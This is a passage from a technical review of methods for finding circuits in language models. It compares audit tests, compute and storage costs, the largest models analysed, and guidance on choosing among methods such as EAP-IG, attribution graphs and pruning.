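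Success on compiled models carries over to trained models even less reliably. A transformer compiled from a program contains little beyond what the program needs, whereas a trained model has backups, parts that cancel each other out, and components that serve many tasks. Compiled models are therefore the easiest version of the problem, and a method that fails on them has a serious fault.

### An audit for missed parts

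A partial search needs a further check on the model at hand, because a benchmark cannot show what the search skipped there. Four tests are practical. The table marks which of them published work has used and which follow by reasoning from the way the searches work:

| Test | Basis | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the budget until the circuit stops changing | Published: Mazur and colleagues compared two budgets, and Bayat Makou and colleagues neighbouring thresholds | A mechanism behind edges too weak for any budget tried |
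| Score a random sample of the nodes the search did not expand | Published for gradient rankings, by Kramár and colleagues; by reasoning for backward searches | A few important nodes among very many |
| Compare with complete edge scoring on a smaller model | Published for gradient scores, in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*; by reasoning for backward searches | Mechanisms that only the large model has |
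| Remove the circuit and test what remains | Published: Bayat Makou and colleagues, *Query Circuits* and Shi and colleagues | Parts that work only together with the circuit |

A graph usually keeps growing as the budget rises, so its size is a poor sign of when to stop. When Mazur and colleagues tripled their budget, the number of nodes doubled but the accuracy of the connections barely improved. A better test is whether the most influential nodes and the faithfulness on new prompts stay the same as the budget rises. The budget should also rise in large steps, because two similar budgets can miss the same route. In the earlier example with nodes a to g, the local search reached c only with its sixth edge, so budgets of four and five edges would both have missed a route that carries 20% of the output.

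A random sample can estimate how common missed parts are, but it can easily miss rare ones. If a search leaves 100,000 nodes unexpanded and none of 300 chosen at random matters, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the nodes matter, but that could still be nearly a thousand. If only ten matter, we would need to test about 26,000 nodes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling more heavily among nodes with large activations improves the odds. The same test works for groups that a hierarchical search rejected early, as long as the sample includes their individual members.

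GPT-2 small is convenient for the comparison on a smaller model because ACDC-style patching can cover all of its 32,491 edges. One would also run the partial search on it and report the share of the strongest edges found and the strongest edge missed. A good result on 12 layers does not guarantee one on 32, since a backward search takes more steps in a deeper model and can miss edges at each step. Repeating the comparison at two or three model sizes would show whether the share falls.

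Removing the circuit tests whether the rest of the model can reach the same answer by a separate route. In the copying experiments, 69 of the 75 removals left no correct answers, and the other six left at most one correct answer in 225. The score after removal needs a baseline for comparison. In *Query Circuits*, what remained after removal scored 0.1 to 0.2 on the multiple-choice tests, the same as random circuits. Corrupted prompts can also distort the test. For both GPT-2 small circuits, Shi and colleagues found that patching the entire model did less damage than patching the circuit alone, but this anomaly disappeared when they used zero ablation.

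The removal test and the sufficiency test are both needed because they detect different omissions. If the circuit fails alone and its removal stops the behaviour, the search has probably missed a part that the circuit depends on. If the circuit works alone and the behaviour survives its removal, the model has another route to the behaviour. Both tests can miss a backup, such as Q in the earlier example with P, Q and R. Q shows up only when one removes P and leaves R in place.

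## What extraction costs and what fidelity it buys

Even if a search takes two seconds, explaining a behaviour can require months of GPU time to train the features, or weeks for someone to read the result. A full accounting covers five things: preparing the units, running the model during the search, memory use, testing the finished circuit and interpreting it. Most of the timings quoted so far cover only the search.

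### One behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model

Take the graph of Llama-7B, with 1,592,881 edges, and a task with 64 prompts that fit in one batch. Assume that a forward pass on the batch takes half a second on one GPU and a backward pass takes a second:

| Search | Passes on a batch | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One intervention per edge | 1,592,881 forward | 9.2 days |
| Gradient scores (EAP) | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 seconds |
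| Averaged gradients (EAP-IG, five steps) | 6 forward, 5 backward | 8 seconds |
| Gradient scores, then patching the top 1,000 edges | 1,002 forward, 1 backward | 8 minutes |
| An attribution graph for each prompt, 8,192 features each | 8,192 backward | 2.3 hours |

A program can batch an attribution graph's backward passes. The last row uses the settings of *CodeCircuit* (2026), which traced Gemma-2-2B on a single GPU with at most 8,192 features per graph and 64 passes per batch. A graph with 8,192 features takes 128 batches, or about two minutes.

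Half a second per test is optimistic. The earlier estimate of nearly four months for the same search implies 6.3 seconds. At that speed, gradient scoring would take 25 seconds, so the ratio between the methods stays the same.

The compute required for learned gates depends on the number of training steps instead of the number of edges. For CodeLlama-13B, Edge Pruning took 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or 1,120 GPU-hours for one task. The 9.2 days in the table are only 221 GPU-hours, but that figure assumes a smaller model and very fast tests.

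Memory can make a method impractical before running time does, as can happen with Edge Pruning. Node pruning needs far less, even though it keeps two copies of the model in memory, as Haider and colleagues point out. For attribution graphs, prompt length is the main problem, and *CodeCircuit* skipped prompts longer than 550 characters.

### Training the features

Heads, MLPs and neurons are already part of the model, but transcoder features must be trained first, and the two minutes per graph do not include that training. *Circuit Tracing* gives rough estimates of the compute needed to train cross-layer transcoders on two Gemma 2 models. For the 2-billion-parameter model, training 2 million features on a billion tokens would take about 210 H100-hours. For the 9-billion-parameter model, training 5 million features on 3 billion tokens would take about 3,844 H100-hours.

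Training a network takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. The estimates therefore imply transcoders with about 63 billion and 383 billion weights, many times more than the models they imitate have. They are so large because each feature has a separate output vector for its own layer and every later one.

The estimates assume that the GPUs run at half their peak speed, which may be hard to achieve. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, present an open-source library for training these transcoders. They trained one for Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, on 300 million tokens. This took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. The transcoder has about 20 billion weights, so the same rule at the same speed gives about 20 GPU-hours. The real run used nearly seven times as many, even though the library skips inactive features once enough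 features are inactive.

Extraction also takes a lot of storage. Training goes faster if the model's activations are already on disk, but for this run they would have filled about 20 TB. Draye and colleagues reduced that to about 4 TB by rounding the activations to eight bits and compressing them. The rounding introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

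Whether training is worthwhile depends on how many prompts will use the features. Suppose that a transcoder for Llama-7B takes the 3,844 hours estimated for the 9-billion-parameter model, and that every prompt needs its own circuit. Interventions on single edges of the intact model can also run 64 at a time. In GPU time, the totals are:

| Method | One prompt | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient scores | 2 seconds or less | 5 minutes |
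| Attribution graphs with existing features | 2 minutes | 356 hours |
| One intervention per edge | 3.5 hours | 34,600 hours |
| Attribution graphs, training the features first | 3,844 hours | 4,200 hours |

Training a transcoder is by far the slowest option for one prompt, but for 10,000 prompts it takes about an eighth as long as intervening on every edge. The two methods take equally long at about 1,100 prompts, or at about 7,900 if training takes seven times as long as estimated.

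Gradient scoring is faster at any number of prompts, so speed is never a reason to train features. The reason to train them is that they may be easier to interpret, though this is disputed. Neuron circuits are also quick to find. Arora and colleagues used one backward pass where their integrated-gradients baseline used ten. If Cammarata's working hypothesis about readable neurons is right, researchers could skip training features altogether.

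### Testing the finished circuit

Testing a circuit can take longer than a fast search. Scoring sufficiency and necessity on one batch of test prompts takes four runs: the full model, the fully ablated model, the circuit alone and the model without the circuit. Comparing the circuit with 100 random ones takes another 100 runs. Deleting each edge of a 1,000-edge circuit in turn, to check whether it is needed, takes 1,000 more. At half a second per run, the tests take about nine minutes, compared with two seconds for the gradient scores.

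Stability tests require repeating the search on different samples. Five searches would take 10 seconds with gradient scores and 46 days with one intervention per edge. Gradient scores are rougher, but their speed partly compensates by making such tests practical.

### The largest models so far

Some behaviours appear only in large models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 26%, about the same as guessing. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how the larger model gets from identifying the right answer to choosing its letter.

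Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and one MLP, for a total of 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs. The logits are the sum of these components' contributions, apart from a rescaling, so one forward pass per prompt was enough to measure each component's direct contribution to the correct answer letter. On average over 128 prompts, 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. The researchers then patched these 45 components individually and together. When all 45 took their activations from a different question, the model usually gave that question's correct letter.

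Ranking components by direct contribution found only the circuit's last step, because a component that works only through later ones makes no direct contribution. One head in layer 24 had a much larger total effect than its direct contribution, because it passes information about the right answer to the heads that choose the letter. Lieberum and colleagues traced some of these earlier connections but describe parts of their circuit diagram as unproven.

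The explanation of the letter-choosing heads was also incomplete. These heads seemed to identify the nth item in a list, and three dimensions of their queries and keys were enough to reproduce this behavior on ordinary questions. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss.

In a post with the same title, Nanda, a co-author of the study, called the work a "many month manual slog". He came away slightly more confident that researchers could work on small models, because the standard techniques still worked at 70 billion parameters and he suspects that circuits are messy at every size. But researchers need a large model to study a behaviour that small models lack, such as the one studied here.

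Hanna and Ameisen (2026) have since traced smaller open models in more detail. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, they built attribution graphs for Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They call this the largest feature-circuit study on open models to date. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model says "an", and its graph contains features for "accountant" that lead to features for saying "a" or "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the model less likely to say "an" where that was correct. Where the model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" more likely, but multiplying random features did not.

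This is good evidence that the features help choose the article. But only a small share of the influence in the graphs passed through them, and the interventions do not show that a graph alone could reproduce the prediction.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* includes transcoders for every layer of the open Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but it includes cross-layer transcoders only for the 270-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter versions. Building the whole collection, which also includes sparse autoencoders, involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

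The detailed public graphs for proprietary models are of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic reports experimenting with attribution graphs as a practical tool in the alignment assessment in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model. Anthropic does not disclose either model's parameter count.

Results for even larger open models usually cover only a small part of the model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes training a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. Collecting activations from a single layer for 3 billion tokens took six hours on 80 GPUs and filled about 33 TB. A circuit would need features for many layers and the connections between them. Yan and colleagues likewise factored only one matrix of a 27-billion-parameter model. Cammarata reports readable neurons in models with trillions of parameters, but these are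 possible parts of a circuit and do not show how the parts connect.

### The methods side by side

The table lists the largest language model for each method among the results described here. Its last column gives the kind of evidence, because the scores use different measures. HAGD's 0.82 on Llama-70B is a ratio of two accuracies, while PIE's 0.55 on Gemma-2-2B with 200 features is a share of the logit difference, so the higher number does not mean a better circuit.

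| Method | Work avoided | Work remaining | Largest model | Fidelity shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Testing combinations of edges | One run per edge | Pythia-1.4B | Task accuracy of the circuit alone |
| Information Flow Routes, s-Trace | Interventions, expanding most nodes | A forward pass and scores for edges | 14 billion parameters (s-Trace) | Overlap with the full prediction (s-Trace) |
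| ACC++ | Tracing the inputs of MLPs | Recomputing attention for each head reached | Gemma-2 2B | Loss of attention when signals are removed |
| Attribution graphs | Intervening on pairs of features, explaining attention | Feature training, one backward pass per expanded node | Qwen-3 14B (open), Claude 3.5 Haiku (proprietary) | Effects of changing chosen features |
| EAP, EAP-IG | Interventions | A few passes for all edges | Llama 3.1 8B | Share of the task score kept |
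| AtP* | Patching most nodes | Gradient estimates, then patching the top nodes | Pythia-12B | Real effects of single nodes |
| Relevance patching on neurons | Interventions, feature training | Two forward passes and one backward | Llama 3.1 8B | Share of the logit difference kept, with attention intact |
| HAP | Training gates on low-scoring edges | Gradient scores, then gate training | GPT-2 small | Accuracy, logit difference and KL divergence |
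| PIE | Describing low-scoring features | Feature training, gradient scores, descriptions | Gemma-2-2B | Share of the logit difference kept, KL divergence |
| CircuitLasso | Interventions, backward passes | One forward pass per prompt, regressions | GPT-2 small (one layer of Gemma-2-9B) | Effects of ablating chosen features |
| Edge Pruning | A separate test for each edge | Gate training with every output stored | CodeLlama-13B | Accuracy, agreement with the model's answers |
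| Node pruning | Decisions about edges | Gate training with two copies of the model | Llama 3.1 8B | KL divergence, accuracy |
| JuntaLearner | Patching heads one at a time | Patching many random sets of heads | Llama 3.1 8B | Damage from removing the chosen heads |
| HAGD | Opening rejected clusters | Feature training, the full graph, clustering | Llama-70B (doubtful figures) | Share of accuracy kept |
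| SWD | Training an auxiliary network | Factoring weights, ranking units | Qwen3.5-27B (one matrix) | Task score relative to its own replacement |
| Direct-effect ranking | Separate runs for most components | One forward pass per prompt, 45 patches, manual analysis | Chinchilla 70B | Answers transferred by patching |

No method in the table combines a very large model, small units, a complete circuit and a strong test of the circuit alone. Attribution graphs and the neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B have small units, but neither explains what attention does.

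### How much a person can read

Interpreting a circuit can take longer than finding it. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits in their sparse models that looked simple, including the one with 12 nodes and 9 edges, and spent about a researcher-day on each. This time included deleting surplus nodes by hand and checking the descriptions by patching. At 12 nodes a day, 200 features would take more than three working weeks. The actual time would probably be longer, because the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of features.

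Chen and colleagues suggest that human understanding deteriorates at 400 or more features. This threshold is a working assumption rather than a measurement, and it seems high. The circuits that researchers have explained part by part usually have ten to thirty parts, such as the 26 attention heads for indirect objects or the 23 neurons that Arora and colleagues picked from 257. Attribution graphs are much larger even after pruning, often with tens of thousands of edges, so people select a smaller part to read.

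Each selection loses some fidelity, as PIE's results with small budgets showed. A diagram that fits on a page can still identify an important mechanism, but its faithfulness has to be measured on the parts it shows, not on the larger circuit it was taken from.

Automated description makes it cheaper to label features. At 2.35 cents per feature, describing all 1,048,576 features in the Llama-3.2-1B transcoder from *CLT-Forge* would cost about $24,600. Like the cost of training, this is a one-time cost that can be spread across many prompts. For a single task, it is cheaper to select features first, as PIE does, and describe only those. But PIE's budget applies to each prompt, so the total cost depends on how many different features appear across all the prompts.

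The descriptions also need testing, and Chen and colleagues use three tests. In the first, a language model writes new texts from the description, and the program checks whether they activate the feature. The second checks whether the description can be used to tell strongly activating texts from weakly activating ones. The third checks whether natural texts that fit the description reliably activate the feature. A description can pass all three and still not explain what the feature does in the circuit, because none of the tests measures its effect on later features.

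Grouping features further reduces the reading. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce the manual work of forming and labelling supernodes. Hanna and Ameisen examined only some of their graphs by hand, then wrote a rule to find similar features in the rest. A feature counted as a planning feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of its ten most activating texts. Such a rule extends an explanation to many prompts, but it finds only the kind of feature someone has already thought to look for.

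### Choosing a method

The best starting point depends on what the researcher has and wants to know:

- For one prompt and a model with existing transcoders, start with an attribution graph. If the question is why a head attended to a particular word, ACC++ is more suitable.
- For one prompt and no transcoders, score neurons with relevance patching. Training transcoders makes sense only if many later studies will use them.
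- For many prompts of the same task, average gradient scores over the prompts and patch the top candidates. EAP-IG is a better default than plain EAP, and the result should be a connected circuit.
- If memory is limited, node pruning can handle an 8-billion-parameter model on one 40 GB GPU. It identifies parts but not which of them exchange information, so the connections need a second search among the parts that remain.
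- If the circuit has to match the model's whole prediction, use Edge Pruning or node pruning with the KL divergence, and expect a result that is too large to read in full.

A fast partial search is usually enough to form a hypothesis about how a behaviour works, because a few interventions can then test the connections that matter. None of these methods can guarantee that the search missed nothing in a large model. The nearest substitutes are patching every edge of a small model and, for a larger one, using AtP* to put a statistical limit on missed effects.
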